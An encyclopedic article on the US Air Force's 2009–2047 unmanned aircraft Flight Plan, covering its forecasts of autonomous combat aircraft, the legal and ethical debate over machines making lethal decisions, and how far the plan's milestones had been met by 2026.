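# The US Air Force's Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047 and its forecast of autonomous aircraft

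## What the Air Force forecast in 2009

The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) sets out in 82 pages how the service meant to develop unmanned aircraft over the next four decades. It is dated 18 May 2009 and signed by Michael Donley, then Secretary of the Air Force, and General Norton Schwartz, then Chief of Staff. A task force under Colonel Eric Mathewson wrote it. The Air Force classified two of the eight annexes, on threats and capability gaps, and left their contents out of the public version. The US Air Force's news release *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009) gives 23 June as the date the two leaders approved the plan, five weeks after the date on the cover.

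Senior officers presented the Flight Plan at the Pentagon on 23 July 2009. According to Gilmore's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*, General William Fraser, the vice chief of staff, called it a template for the Air Force of 2047, the service's centenary year. Mathewson was more guarded and spoke of "concepts and possibilities" that would be filled in over time. In February 2014, the Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector*, which covered what the service by then called remotely piloted aircraft and extended only to 2038.

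An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) consists of an aircraft with no crew on board, its control station, its data links and its payload. The two most important in 2009 were the MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper, both armed and both flown by people on the ground, often by satellite from another continent. Their great advantage was endurance. Predators spent 6,000 hours finding Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, before two F-16 fighters killed him in a six-minute attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009). Commanders wanted more of this surveillance than the Air Force could supply. Briefing slides by Lieutenant General David Deptula, the service's intelligence chief, show Predator and Reaper patrols rising from 5 in 2004 to 38 in 2009 (Deptula (2009), in *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*). The official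 goal was originally 21 patrols by 2010 but rose to 50 and then to 65, as the head of the Predator and Reaper programme office told a museum audience in early 2010 (Coombs, in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*).

The Air Force was already about 100 UAS pilots short. It expected to need nearly 15,000 airmen to reach its goals, including about 1,650 pilots, 1,440 sensor operators, 5,300 people to process and analyse the pictures and 5,500 maintainers. Much of the Flight Plan seems intended to address this staffing problem.

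### The terms

The Flight Plan used "automation" for systems that follow preprogrammed decision logic, such as an aircraft that lands itself or one that changes course when its sensors detect bad weather. The end state was "full autonomy", which the Flight Plan never defined exactly. Its closest description was in a passage on the years after 2025, when artificial intelligence would let aircraft make and carry out complex decisions and targeting systems would learn.

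The Flight Plan described combat with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of the steps a fighter goes through for each action. It forecast that humans would move from being "in the loop", where they must approve an action before the machine takes it, to being "on the loop", where they watch the machine act and can override it.

In multi-aircraft control, one pilot directs several aircraft at once. In swarming, one person directs a group of aircraft that use a wireless network to avoid one another and divide tasks among themselves. A loyal wingman is an unmanned aircraft that accompanies a crewed one. It might scout, attack air defences or carry extra weapons for the crewed aircraft to use.

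### Four stages

The planners started with the force they wanted and worked backwards to list the steps that would lead to it from 2009. They sorted the steps into four stages by US fiscal year (FY), which begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The steps cover doctrine, training, careers and purchasing as well as machines.

The first stage, FY09–10, aimed to get more flying out of the same crews. Machines would handle simple, repetitive parts of a mission, especially the hours of transit between the runway and the patrol area, while a human stayed in the loop throughout. This stage has the most precise deadlines in the document. The table lists the main ones, including one that runs to FY14.

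| Action | Deadline | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate a high-altitude airship | Q3 FY09 | April–June 2009 |
| Propose a policy for flying UAS in US civil airspace | Q4 FY09 | July–September 2009 |
| Set up two squadrons of small UAS | FY10 | By September 2010 |
| Demonstrate modular payloads for a future medium-sized aircraft | FY10 | By September 2010 |
| Demonstrate equipment to sense and avoid other aircraft | Q3 FY10 | April–June 2010 |
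| Put improved multi-aircraft control in Predator and Reaper ground stations | Q4 FY10 | July–September 2010 |
| Demonstrate automatic take-off and landing on the Reaper | Q4 FY10 | July–September 2010 |
| Demonstrate electronic attack, such as jamming, from the Reaper | Q4 FY10 | July–September 2010 |
| Demonstrate a simulator for up to all initial crew training | Q4 FY10 | July–September 2010 |
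| Protect Predator and Reaper communications | FY14 | By September 2014 |

The US Air Force committed to these actions only "if funding and resources can be identified", after weighing them against existing programmes. The deadline for the airship had already passed when Fraser and his colleagues spoke to the press.

The Flight Plan forecast that, with new ground stations for multi-aircraft control, one pilot and four sensor operators could control up to four aircraft during "benign operations". Four aircraft with a pilot and a sensor operator each need eight people, so a crew of five would save 37.5%. This is close to the saving of "up to 40%" that the Flight Plan expected for transit flight, but the calculation is only an illustration, because the Flight Plan does not show how it reached its figure. As long as every aircraft keeps its own sensor operator, the crew for *n* aircraft falls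 from 2*n* to *n* + 1, so the saving stays below one half.

Mathewson, whose slides followed Deptula's in the same briefing, gave a larger figure because he counted only pilots. Fifty patrols needed 500 pilots, plus 70 for aircraft in transit. If multi-aircraft control halved the number of patrol pilots and removed the need for transit pilots, 250 would remain, a saving of 56%. If half the patrols also ran automatically, the number would fall to 150. Mathewson's slide gives that saving as 64%, but its figures come to 74%. Pilots and sensor operators, however, made up only about a fifth of the people the planners said they needed. Larger savings would have to come from the analysts and maintainers, whose work the planners proposed to automate later.

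The second stage, FY10–15, was mostly about purchasing. The Air Force did not own the data rights to the Predator, the Reaper or the large RQ-4 Global Hawk, and the planners complained that such proprietary systems delayed the innovation autonomy required. A manufacturer might be unable to change the operating system easily while also meeting its contract targets. The planners' remedy was to standardize the connections between aircraft and control station, and between aircraft and payload, so that competing firms could supply better parts. Machines would gain automatic functions gradually as those parts arrived. Crews would still run the missions, and UAS personnel would work with research schools on automation. The planners wrote that all the later steps depended on this one.

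By the third stage, FY15–25, unmanned aircraft were to fly among other traffic anywhere in the world. The obstacle was the rule that pilots must see and avoid other aircraft. An aircraft with nobody on board needs sensors and software to do this, and in 2009 regulators had not settled how far away such a system must detect another aircraft or how wide a view it needs. The same technology would let unmanned aircraft fly in formation with each other and with crewed aircraft. Software would also sort the video and still imagery that, in the plan's words, "falls on the floor" because analysts have no time for it. People would still manage the missions and turn the sorted material into knowledge of the enemy. The Air Force would offer them full careers in the field, where most people had previously served only one tour.

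The fourth stage, FY25–47, is headed "Path Toward Full Autonomy". Aircraft were to refuel in the air automatically, engage targets automatically, swarm and in some cases fly at hypersonic speed. Machines would do routine maintenance on the ground. The Flight Plan treated target recognition as a hard problem. Systems at the time usually compared sensor data with a stored template of the target, which became slower and more complex as the variety of targets and surroundings grew. Future systems would therefore have to learn, and members of a swarm might learn from one another. A small number of "mission directors" would command the swarms and could still raise or lower the level of autonomy. Much of the remaining human work would move from the flight line to software engineers' offices, and tactics would increasingly be chosen before take-off.

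### The aircraft

The Flight Plan proposed families of aircraft in four classes: small, medium ("fighter sized"), large ("tanker sized") and special. The small class included machines that could fly inside buildings. Successive versions of one large airframe would eventually take on airlift, refuelling, surveillance and bombing. The special class included hypersonic aircraft. The planners thought the engines and heat-resistant materials for these would take about 20 years to develop.

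The Flight Plan describes the medium-sized aircraft, the MQ-M, in the most detail. The Air Force wanted it by 2020. It would have one core airframe with interchangeable payloads and go through three versions by 2047.

The first, MQ-Ma, would do roughly what the Reaper did, but in all weathers and with more help from software. Its missions would be surveillance, strike, close support of ground troops and electronic warfare. It would take off and land by itself, and as automation matured, its operators would direct it to the patrol area without controlling it on the way. It would also introduce the first level of loyal wingman capability. MQ-Mb might add attacks on air defences, strikes on enemy forces before they reach the battle, the recovery of stranded personnel and the evacuation of the wounded. One pilot could command several of these aircraft as a swarm, including on lethal missions.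 The US Air Force listed defensive air combat, missile defence and strategic attack only for the last version, MQ-Mc.

Leaving air combat until late made sense because Predators and Reapers flew in skies that the United States controlled. In December 2002, a Predator fired a missile at an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter, and the MiG shot the Predator down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At the launch of the Flight Plan, Deptula compared unmanned aircraft to the crewed aircraft of the 1920s and told reporters that replacing fighters and their pilots was a long way off, Gilmore reported.

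### Three claims about 2047

The Flight Plan became known beyond the military for a few paragraphs in section 4.6, "Path to Autonomy". They contain three claims of different kinds.

The Flight Plan predicted that by 2047 technology would be able to cut the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) to "micro or nano-seconds". Read literally, this cannot be right, because light travels only about 300 metres in a microsecond and 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. An aircraft could not observe a distant target in that time, let alone hit it. The figure makes sense for the computing between seeing and acting, which is probably what the planners meant, since they wrote of the loop shrinking into a "perceive and act" vector.

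The Flight Plan also forecast that advances in AI would enable systems to make combat decisions and act on them within legal and policy limits "without necessarily requiring human input". This is a forecast of technical ability, and it leaves open how much autonomy people would allow. The sentence contains no date, though it closely follows the one about 2047.

The Flight Plan made authority for a machine to make lethal decisions "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions". It listed those questions: whether machines should have this ability at all, in what circumstances commanders should use it, who is responsible for mistakes, and what limits the systems need. It also warned that the technology for nuclear strike might be ready before the safeguards. It gave no date by which leaders would decide and did not predict their answer. It called for the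 debate to happen in the near term, so that it would guide the technology rather than follow it. However, a policy item labelled "Autonomy" first appears on the plan's charts of planned actions in the last stage, FY25–47.

Even if leaders gave their approval, the planners expected commanders to set the degree of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of one, much as they set rules of engagement for people. Humans would monitor the system and could override it instantly. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about speed, because a supervisor can call off a mission or stop the next attack but can't catch a decision that a computer makes and carries out within microseconds. The Flight Plan does not discuss this problem.

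The forecast is usually shortened to "fully autonomous by 2047", which combines the three claims and omits the condition. The headline of Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) does this, although the article mentions both the legal constraints and the human override. In a passage on data links, the *Flight Plan* advised keeping crewed aircraft able to strike strategic targets, in case the country lacked secure links or "the political will to use autonomous strikes". The forecast would therefore be consistent with an Air Force that had highly capable aircraft in 2047 but still required a person to approve each attack.

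The forecast is also hard to score because the Flight Plan gives no probabilities. It also gives no test for full autonomy, such as a mission an aircraft must complete alone or an error rate it must stay under, so two people could disagree about whether the same aircraft in 2047 fulfilled the prediction. The near-term actions are easier to check because most of them name a piece of equipment and a quarter of the year.

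The dates also rest on ten assumptions that the US Air Force listed at the start and did not argue for. They depend mostly on two of these, that industry would deliver the needed technology in time and that the Air Force could reach every benchmark within its budget. A third was that combat in 2047 would have such range and lethality that it would require unmanned systems. The Air Force called the Flight Plan a living document and expected to update it, but offered no second timetable in case the money or the technology came late.

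## Views for and against letting aircraft decide to kill

Press reports on the Flight Plan highlighted the prospect of aircraft that choose their own targets. Engadget put it in the headline, though its writer complained that the plan had "literally no details" on how anyone would build them. Computerwoche, a German computing weekly, listed the ability to attack without human help among the new roles for drones. It gave as much space to the safeguards, including the requirement that the aircraft earn "a level of trust approaching that of humans" who fly the same missions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported before the Pentagon briefing that drones would replace crewed aircraft as the Air Force's dominant capability. A later article in the magazine added that the plan did not forecast the end of crewed aviation.

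The officers at the briefing preferred to talk about people. General Fraser said that "highly skilled airmen" were at the heart of the unmanned systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit*. Colonel Mathewson praised the ground control station as a "1-G cockpit", which stays on the ground and can always take a fresh crew. These remarks fairly described the Predator and Reaper in 2009 but are less relevant to 2047, when the planners expected the crew to have become supervisors.

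### The planners' case

The Flight Plan started from the limits of the human body. People tire, react slowly and cannot work in contaminated air, and it called unmanned aircraft "compelling" for missions where such limits matter. For air combat, the most important limit was reaction speed. The side that completes the OODA loop first can act while its opponent is still responding to a situation that has already changed. If software can complete the loop before a person has noticed the threat, an air force that waits for human approval of every shot will lose to one that does not.

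The Flight Plan also warned that adversaries were seeking automation for their own unmanned aircraft, and described fast machine response as critical to countering them. If that was right, American restraint would leave American aircraft slower than the enemy's without keeping people in charge of air combat.

The planners thought commanders could gain this speed without giving up control, because they could set rules of engagement for machines as they do for pilots, who apply those rules without asking permission for each decision. For example, an aircraft might have complete freedom to shoot down incoming missiles but none to attack a building in a city.

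The case for autonomy is strongest in defence against fast weapons, where armed forces have accepted automatic fire for decades. The Phalanx, a 20 mm gun that protects ships, searches for and tracks incoming threats by itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2014 that most people in the debate found autonomy more acceptable for defending an air base or a ship, although the technology was ahead of agreement on how it should be used. Speed matters much less for the work that Predators and Reapers mostly did, because a crew that has watched a house for days gains nothing from deciding a quarter of a second sooner.

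### Doubters within the Air Force

Nine months after the Flight Plan's launch, Major Adam Palmer argued in *Autonomous UAS* (2010), a student paper at the Air Force's Air Command and Staff College, that the service could never rely on autonomous aircraft alone. He drew heavily on Deptula's briefing slides about the plan, taking from them the list of future missions and a schedule under which doctrine would begin to cover "autonomous target engagement" between FY10 and FY15. He also repeated Mathewson's figure of a 64% saving in pilots, but presented it as a cut that swarms would make in all personnel.

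Palmer called reliable identification of targets "the most daunting task". He did not expect flying to be the obstacle, since the Global Hawk already flew reconnaissance missions autonomously and Boeing had used a modified Learjet in 2006 to show that automatic refuelling was feasible. Fixed targets were easy, because cruise missiles already flew to coordinates. An aircraft could find an air defence radar by its emissions and might recognize a tank by its shape. But Palmer thought it unrealistic to expect a machine to tell insurgents who wore no uniform from civilians. He concluded that the Air Force needed crewed, remotely flown and autonomous aircraft.

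He also found a problem with the data link. Iraqi insurgents had used $26 software to watch live video from American drones. An aircraft with no link to the ground would be safe from hackers, but nobody could call off its attack. The Flight Plan's human override therefore depends on a connection that any capable enemy will try to break.

Palmer was less convincing on whether autonomous aircraft would make war more likely. Critics feared that leaders would go to war more readily if no Americans were at risk. Palmer replied that the Air Force had only 13,305 pilots, less than 1% of the US military, so removing them would hardly change the public's exposure to war. But his own account of the 1999 Kosovo war suggests that even a handful of pilots can have a large political effect. NATO lost 25 unmanned aircraft there and few people noticed, whereas he thought the capture of even a few pilots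 might have broken the alliance.

The dispute sharpened in 2014, when Captain Michael Byrnes, an experienced Predator and Reaper pilot, argued in *Nightfall* for a "tactically autonomous, machine-piloted aircraft" in air-to-air combat. According to The Week's *This laser-armed drone could blow fighter jets out of the sky*, he called his proposed fighter the FQ-X and expected machines to win because they would decide faster.

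Major Michael Kreuzer, in *Examining Future Of Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles And Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, replied in 2015 that better technology would not be enough. He quoted the Flight Plan only once, by way of the *Los Angeles Times*, and read its phrase "potentially reducing cost" as a sign that the Air Force itself was unsure the aircraft would save money. He also expected a political disadvantage, because sending machines can suggest to allies and enemies that a state is not very committed.

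Kreuzer's technical argument was that people had been predicting since the 1940s that human-level AI was about a generation away. Byrnes had relied on research in approximate dynamic programming, a method that estimates the value of each possible manoeuvre because calculating every future course of the fight would take too long. Kreuzer objected that such a program still worked within assumptions its designers had made before the war and did not truly learn.

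That objection is much weaker now. In 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight in the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The agent had learned its tactics by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error.

Byrnes, however, had become more cautious by 2025. He and three other Air Force officers wrote that the service was moving towards autonomous combat aircraft too soon (Browne, Harp and colleagues, *Ready, Fire, Aim*). They pointed out that the AlphaDogfight agent had received its opponent's exact position, speed and direction throughout. In a real fight, a pilot's displays may show friendly aircraft as enemies or show aircraft that do not exist, and the enemy tries to make these errors worse. There is also little combat to learn from. The officers counted only two occasions since 1999 when American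 pilots had shot down crewed fighters, the later in 2017.

Their third concern was deliberate deception. They cited an experiment in which researchers altered radar images too slightly for a person to notice, causing target-recognition software to misidentify military vehicles up to 64% of the time. Browne and colleagues saw these problems as limits of the technology that money and time might not remove.

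Some of their evidence was already weak when they wrote that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous cars successfully, since the company was by then carrying paying passengers in driverless cars. Their claim that the most advanced algorithms can only rework their training data also looks weak now. Their point about perfect information is much harder to dismiss, because better tactics do not help an aircraft that has misidentified what it is looking at. But their warning was about plans for the 2030s, and it is compatible with the Flight Plan's forecast for 2047.

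### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch (2012) asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Its report *Losing Humanity*, produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, defined these as weapons that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention.

Much of the case against rests on the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued that engineers cannot program the first rule because they have no usable definition of a civilian. The law describes a civilian mostly as someone who is not a combatant. Soldiers use common sense to tell the difference, such as when they notice that an armed man is guarding his sheep or that a fighter is trying to surrender.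 In 2009, Sharkey helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Palmer expected to be the first of many groups to lobby for restrictions. Human Rights Watch added that machines would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers even when the law would allow them to kill.

The argument about responsibility would apply even to a fairly accurate machine. Suppose an autonomous aircraft attacks a wedding. The commander who launched it did not choose the target and may have had good reason to trust it. The programmer wrote the software years earlier and never intended such an attack. The manufacturer delivered what the Air Force ordered, and a court cannot meaningfully punish the aircraft. The killing may then be unlawful without anyone meeting the legal test of guilt. Human Rights Watch argued that this would weaken the law's power to deter later violations.

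Air Force officers also took the problem seriously. Palmer thought that attacking a fixed target chosen in advance raised no new difficulty, because the law could treat the aircraft like a cruise missile. He saw a difficulty when the aircraft picked targets during the mission. Kreuzer argued that a state remains responsible for its armed forces and exercises that responsibility through its officers. He doubted that political leaders would let a machine make a decision that could be a crime, or escalate a war, unless they could hold a person accountable for it.

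One remedy is to hold the commander who launches the aircraft responsible for whatever it does. This would give commanders a strong reason to be careful, but it could also punish them for malfunctions that no reasonable person would have foreseen. If courts excuse commanders in such cases, then once again no one is held responsible. Compensation from the state would help the victims but would not settle who was guilty.

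Two successive UN special rapporteurs on extrajudicial executions, independent experts who report on unlawful killings, raised concerns about lethal robots. In his final report in 2010, Alston asked for urgent study of the robots' legal and ethical implications. His successor, Christof Heyns, presented the report that October and said that human rights groups had left the concerns "almost entirely unexamined", according to The Express Tribune (2010). In May 2013, Heyns warned the UN Human Rights Council of "mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause" in development (Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*). This moratorium would have left open the question of a permanent ban.

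Heyns also objected on grounds of dignity. Machines "lack morality and mortality", he said, and so should not have power over human life and death (JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013)). This objection would apply however accurate the machines became. It is also the hardest objection to limit to robots, since landmines and artillery shells lack morality too. A defender of Heyns could answer that a person chose where to aim the shell. Testing the machines cannot settle whether that difference matters morally when the victim dies either way.

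### The case for regulation

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) that a ban on autonomous weapons would fail because autonomy develops in small steps. A system that at first helps a pilot aim later proposes targets, and eventually fires unless the pilot objects. They saw no obvious place for a treaty to set a limit, and a state could exceed most limits with a software update that inspectors would never see. They also thought a ban might lead to more civilian deaths if machines turned out to harm fewer civilians than people do. They wanted governments to develop common standards and review each weapon as the technology advanced.

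Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, responded to *Losing Humanity* in 2013. He distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. A machine that cannot recognize civilians would be illegal to use in a town, but a commander might lawfully send it against tanks in an empty desert or warships far from shipping lanes. In his view, the commander who chose the place would be responsible. His argument answers the claim that such weapons must always be illegal, but it does not guarantee that commanders would use them only in places without civilians.

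Kreuzer used *Losing Humanity*'s own distinction between "automatic" and fully autonomous weapons to argue for air defence by unmanned aircraft. The Human Rights Watch report treated defences such as the Phalanx as automatic, and asked for closer scrutiny of them but did not class them with killer robots. Kreuzer reasoned that if a ship may have such a gun, an air force may have a network of unmanned aircraft that defends its own airspace in the same way. Offensive air-to-air missions under human control would be a small step further. This progression would look much like Anderson and Waxman's gradual steps.

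Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the most ambitious argument, that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Machines do not become frightened or vengeful, and they can hold their fire even at the risk of being destroyed. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the law and the rules of engagement and block any that violated them. Palmer described Arkin's idea as an application of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which cannot be quite right, because the first law forbids a robot to injure any human being. Like Arkin, Palmer judged machines by comparison with humans, writing that a machine did not have to be perfect, "just as good as humans".

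This is a reasonable standard, but autonomous aircraft should be compared with remotely piloted ones. Because nobody is on board a Reaper, its crew in Nevada can wait to be sure of a target without putting themselves in danger, even without autonomy. Autonomy could add freedom from anger and fatigue, but that helps only if the machine can recognize what it is attacking. Arkin's governor cannot block an attack on civilians if the sensors have classified them as soldiers.

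### Can a person override a machine in time?

The Flight Plan answered most of these worries with a human on the loop, who could override the aircraft instantly. A person takes about 0.25 seconds to react to a simple signal such as a light. If the machine completes a cycle in one microsecond, it completes 250,000 cycles in that time. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up and back down, so a distant supervisor sees events 0.24 seconds late, and the command to stop takes another 0.24 seconds to arrive. The total delay is about 0.73 seconds, or 730,000 cycles, plus the time the supervisor needs to judge whether a target is a tank or a bus.

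A fast decision does not always have an immediate effect, however. A missile travelling at one kilometre per second takes 20 seconds to reach a target 20 kilometres away, and a supervisor could still divert it in that time if it has its own data link. A laser allows no such interval, and a gun at close range allows hardly any. The supervisor must also notice a mistake, which becomes harder with every aircraft added to the swarm. If designers make the machine wait for the supervisor before firing, they give up the speed that was the reason for making it autonomous.

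Defenders of autonomy can reply that a commander can exercise control before the final moments of an attack. We say that a commander controls a cruise missile attack because the commander chose the target, even though nobody approves the missile's final turn. The commander of an autonomous aircraft could likewise set limits before take-off on where it may fight, for how long and against what. The Flight Plan's proposal to set autonomy by mission type and phase fits this idea well. Palmer described a version in which machines could attack other machines freely but needed human consent to kill people.

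Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In 1988, the US Navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, with people in the loop. Palmer cited this as a case in which humans merely "rubber stamp" a computer's targeting decision. Careful limits set in advance might protect civilians better than a tired operator with a few seconds to decide.

The objection to this reply is that a machine can only keep to limits it can measure. An aircraft can check its position, the time or the frequency of a radar, but to obey "Do not attack civilians" it must first decide who is a civilian, which is the judgement the limit was supposed to control. Commanders also cannot foresee everything, since a school may have moved into a barracks after the last reconnaissance flight, or the enemy may have learned to imitate a permitted target. Limits set in advance therefore give commanders real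 control when an aircraft is operating over an empty sea or against incoming missiles, but much less in a town.

Much of the disagreement about the future the Flight Plan forecasts depends on whether machines will be able to identify targets and fight reliably against an enemy who is trying to deceive them, and whether governments will settle the rules before they have the weapons. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared (Human Rights Watch, 2013), but an early policy can still leave the hardest questions open.

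## Has the technology kept to the schedule?

By December 2026, the first three stages of the Flight Plan were over and the last, which runs to 2047, was two years old. The table gives each main item one of five verdicts: met on time, met late, dropped, not yet due, or not knowable from public sources. Some of the "not knowable" items clearly missed their date, but public sources don't show whether the Air Force finished them later. The last column separates problems with money and priorities from technical ones, because the Air Force promised its near-term actions only if it could fund them.

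| Item | Due by | Verdict | Main reason for delay or cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude airship demonstration | June 2009 | Dropped | Technology and cost |
| Sense-and-avoid demonstration | June 2010 | Not knowable | Priorities, then a lack of standards |
| Improved multi-aircraft control in ground stations | September 2010 | Not knowable (missed its date) | Money and priorities |
| Automatic take-off and landing on the Reaper | September 2010 | Met late (by 2018) | Priorities |
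| Electronic attack from the Reaper | September 2010 | Met late (2013) | Unclear |
| Modular payloads, full crew simulator, two squadrons of small UAS | September 2010 | Not knowable | Unclear |
| Protected Predator and Reaper communications | September 2014 | Not knowable (work began by 2012) | Unclear |
| Medium-sized aircraft (MQ-M) | 2020 | Dropped | Money and priorities |
| Software to sort surveillance video | September 2025 | Met on time | None |
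| Automatic refuelling, automatic attack, swarming, hypersonic flight | 2047 | Not yet due | None |

### The near-term equipment

Automatic landing technology existed long before Reaper crews used it. The Flight Plan called for a demonstration in FY10 and a limited version in service in FY11. ASDNews' *USAF Completes 1st Auto-Land Using MQ-9 Block 5* (2018) reports that a Block 5 Reaper, the newest version, first landed itself on 7 August 2018 and took off by itself two days later. An older Reaper may have done it sooner, so the demonstration took place in 2018 at the latest.

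Operational use took another three years. Operational test pilots first tried the system in February 2021 (Rio Rosado, *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*). That July, a crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada used a satellite link to taxi a Reaper and take off from Creech, 55.6 miles away, Air Combat Command reported. Until then, every Reaper had needed a specialized crew at the airfield to launch and land it. On 3 August 2021, an attack squadron at Creech became the first in its wing to use the system on a routine training flight (Bernard, *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability*). Student crews now learn to use it too, but people must still monitor flight safety, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

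The planners had blamed the early delays partly on the manufacturer, General Atomics, which had limited capacity to develop the system. But the company's Gray Eagle, an Army aircraft related to the Predator, was already landing itself. *RPA Vector*, the 2014 successor to the Flight Plan, called automatic take-off and landing a proven capability of the Pentagon's unmanned aircraft. It also listed it, along with multi-aircraft control and sense-and-avoid equipment, among upgrades that the Air Force might have to reprioritize because of newer missions.

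Multi-aircraft control was not new in 2009 either. Crews had already flown thousands of combat hours with it, and the US Air Force planned only to fit an improved version to the last seven to ten Predator and Reaper ground stations produced. Yet in 2014, the Air Force still had to develop a workstation from which one crew could manage several aircraft in transit, and crews were still spending hours flying each aircraft to its patrol area. Beyond transit, the technology did limit what one crew could do. The Air Force thought that, in the near term, one crew could control several aircraft only in uncontested skies, without using weapons, and against stationary targets. This ruled out watching people's activities, which was most of what Predators did. In late 2023, Air Force Special Operations Command had a single crew control three Reapers in a test, but that is still some way from equipping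 the ordinary force.

The 2009 Flight Plan acknowledged that urgent requests from commanders had taken precedence over sense-and-avoid equipment. It is unclear whether the demonstration planned for spring 2010 took place. By 2014, the Air Force thought the technology demonstrated so far might be good enough, but regulators had not set the requirements for certifying it. The Army had opened a ground-based system at El Mirage, California, in April 2011, but suspended it and moved it to Utah because of continuing regulatory differences. The third stage of the Flight Plan was supposed to end in September 2025 with unmanned aircraft flying among other traffic anywhere in the world, but large military drones generally still needed special permission to use American civil airspace.

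The high-altitude airship had more serious technical problems. In July 2011, the Army launched a Lockheed Martin prototype meant to fly at 60,000 feet, but it reached only about 32,000 and came down in Pennsylvania. The Air Force cancelled its own Blue Devil 2, a lower-flying surveillance airship, in 2012 before it flew a mission. The Flight Plan had said in 2009 that high-altitude balloons were under development and could be available in the near to medium term, and the Air Force repeated that sentence almost word for word in 2014.

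In 2013, about three years after the Flight Plan's deadline, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman used a pod on a company-owned Reaper to jam radars during a Marine Corps exercise.

Progress on protected communications is harder to judge. The Flight Plan called for VORTEX, an encrypted radio, to be on the aircraft in FY10 and for fully secure links by FY14. Technicians began fitting VORTEX to Predators between April and June 2012 and to Reapers a year later, two to three years late but before the final deadline. This first version could only transmit, so it could protect the video that Iraqi insurgents had been watching but not the commands sent to the aircraft. The Air Force was still planning the two-way version in February 2014, and it is not clear whether the whole fleet had secure links by the end of FY14 that September.

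### The aircraft that the Air Force did not build

The MQ-X was meant to replace the Reaper, and the planners expected it to develop into the first version of the MQ-M. They thought a delay could help, because a later MQ-X could include more of the MQ-M's features. The MQ-X was still delayed when the Air Force abandoned it.

Lieutenant General Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, told a conference that "we don't see a need to invest in MQ-X", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No MQ-X*. The Air Force would spend fiscal year 2013 watching the Navy's programme for an unmanned aircraft that could strike from carriers, and would keep buying Reapers. It had one jet-powered Predator C for testing but did not intend to develop it as a replacement. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* reported on 2 March 2012 that the Air Force had cancelled the MQ-X and would spend more on technology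 to analyse the data its drones already collected. The Air Force also halved that year's planned Reaper purchases from 48 to 24, partly because of budget cuts.

Nobody in these accounts blamed the technology. James's explanation was about need, but it is not fully convincing, because Air Force officials were already saying that the Reaper could not survive in contested airspace. Waiting for the Navy did not help either, because in 2016 the Navy turned its strike and surveillance programme into one for an unmanned tanker, the MQ-25.

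The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, and in 2020 it still had the Reaper and no MQ-M. The weakness that officials had acknowledged in 2012 led to Reaper losses in the war with Iran, and the Air Force responded by speeding up its plans for a cheaper and more expendable successor (Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses*).

Data analysis is the only item in the table that was clearly on time. The planners wanted software to sort surveillance video by FY25. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to do this with machine learning, and analysts in the Middle East were using its first software by the end of that year. People still had to interpret what the software found, as the planners had expected. Unlike the other items, this one needed no new aircraft, radio or change in airspace rules.

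### The 2014 revision

The Air Force had intended to repeat the planning process every year, but it replaced the Flight Plan with *RPA Vector*, which it said would balance the earlier ambitions with "the reality of constrained resources". The Flight Plan had assumed that every benchmark would fit within the budget, and that assumption failed in less than five years.

The US Air Force now forecast a more modest version of autonomy. It had expected machines to complete the OODA loop in microseconds, but now it expected autonomy to speed up the loop within 25 years by giving "critical information to decision makers" far faster than humans could. The first priority was to process sensor data on board the aircraft, which would save bandwidth and analysts' time. The Air Force still thought machines might one day select and attack targets on their own, and repeated that it would have to deal with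 the legal and moral concerns first.

Some of the changes are small edits to sentences copied from the Flight Plan. The Flight Plan said that the aircraft in a swarm would "fly autonomously to an area of interest", which by 2014 had become flying there "semi-autonomously on a pre-programmed route". The Flight Plan also gave the final version of the MQ-M almost every mission, whereas in 2014 the Air Force wrote that it did not expect any one aircraft to do everything.

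The dates also slipped. A next-generation successor to the Predator was now expected to enter service around 2030, ten years later than the MQ-M. Loyal wingmen were expected to work fully with crewed aircraft between 2029 and 2034, although the Flight Plan had scheduled a first version with the MQ-Ma by 2020. In 2013 the Air Force Research Laboratory stopped developing Foxhunt, software that let small drones divide the tracking of targets among themselves, to pursue other objectives.

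### AI in a real fighter

After the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, DARPA and the Air Force moved the research to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that its computers could make it fly like other aircraft. AI software first flew it in December 2022 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Over the next ten months, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

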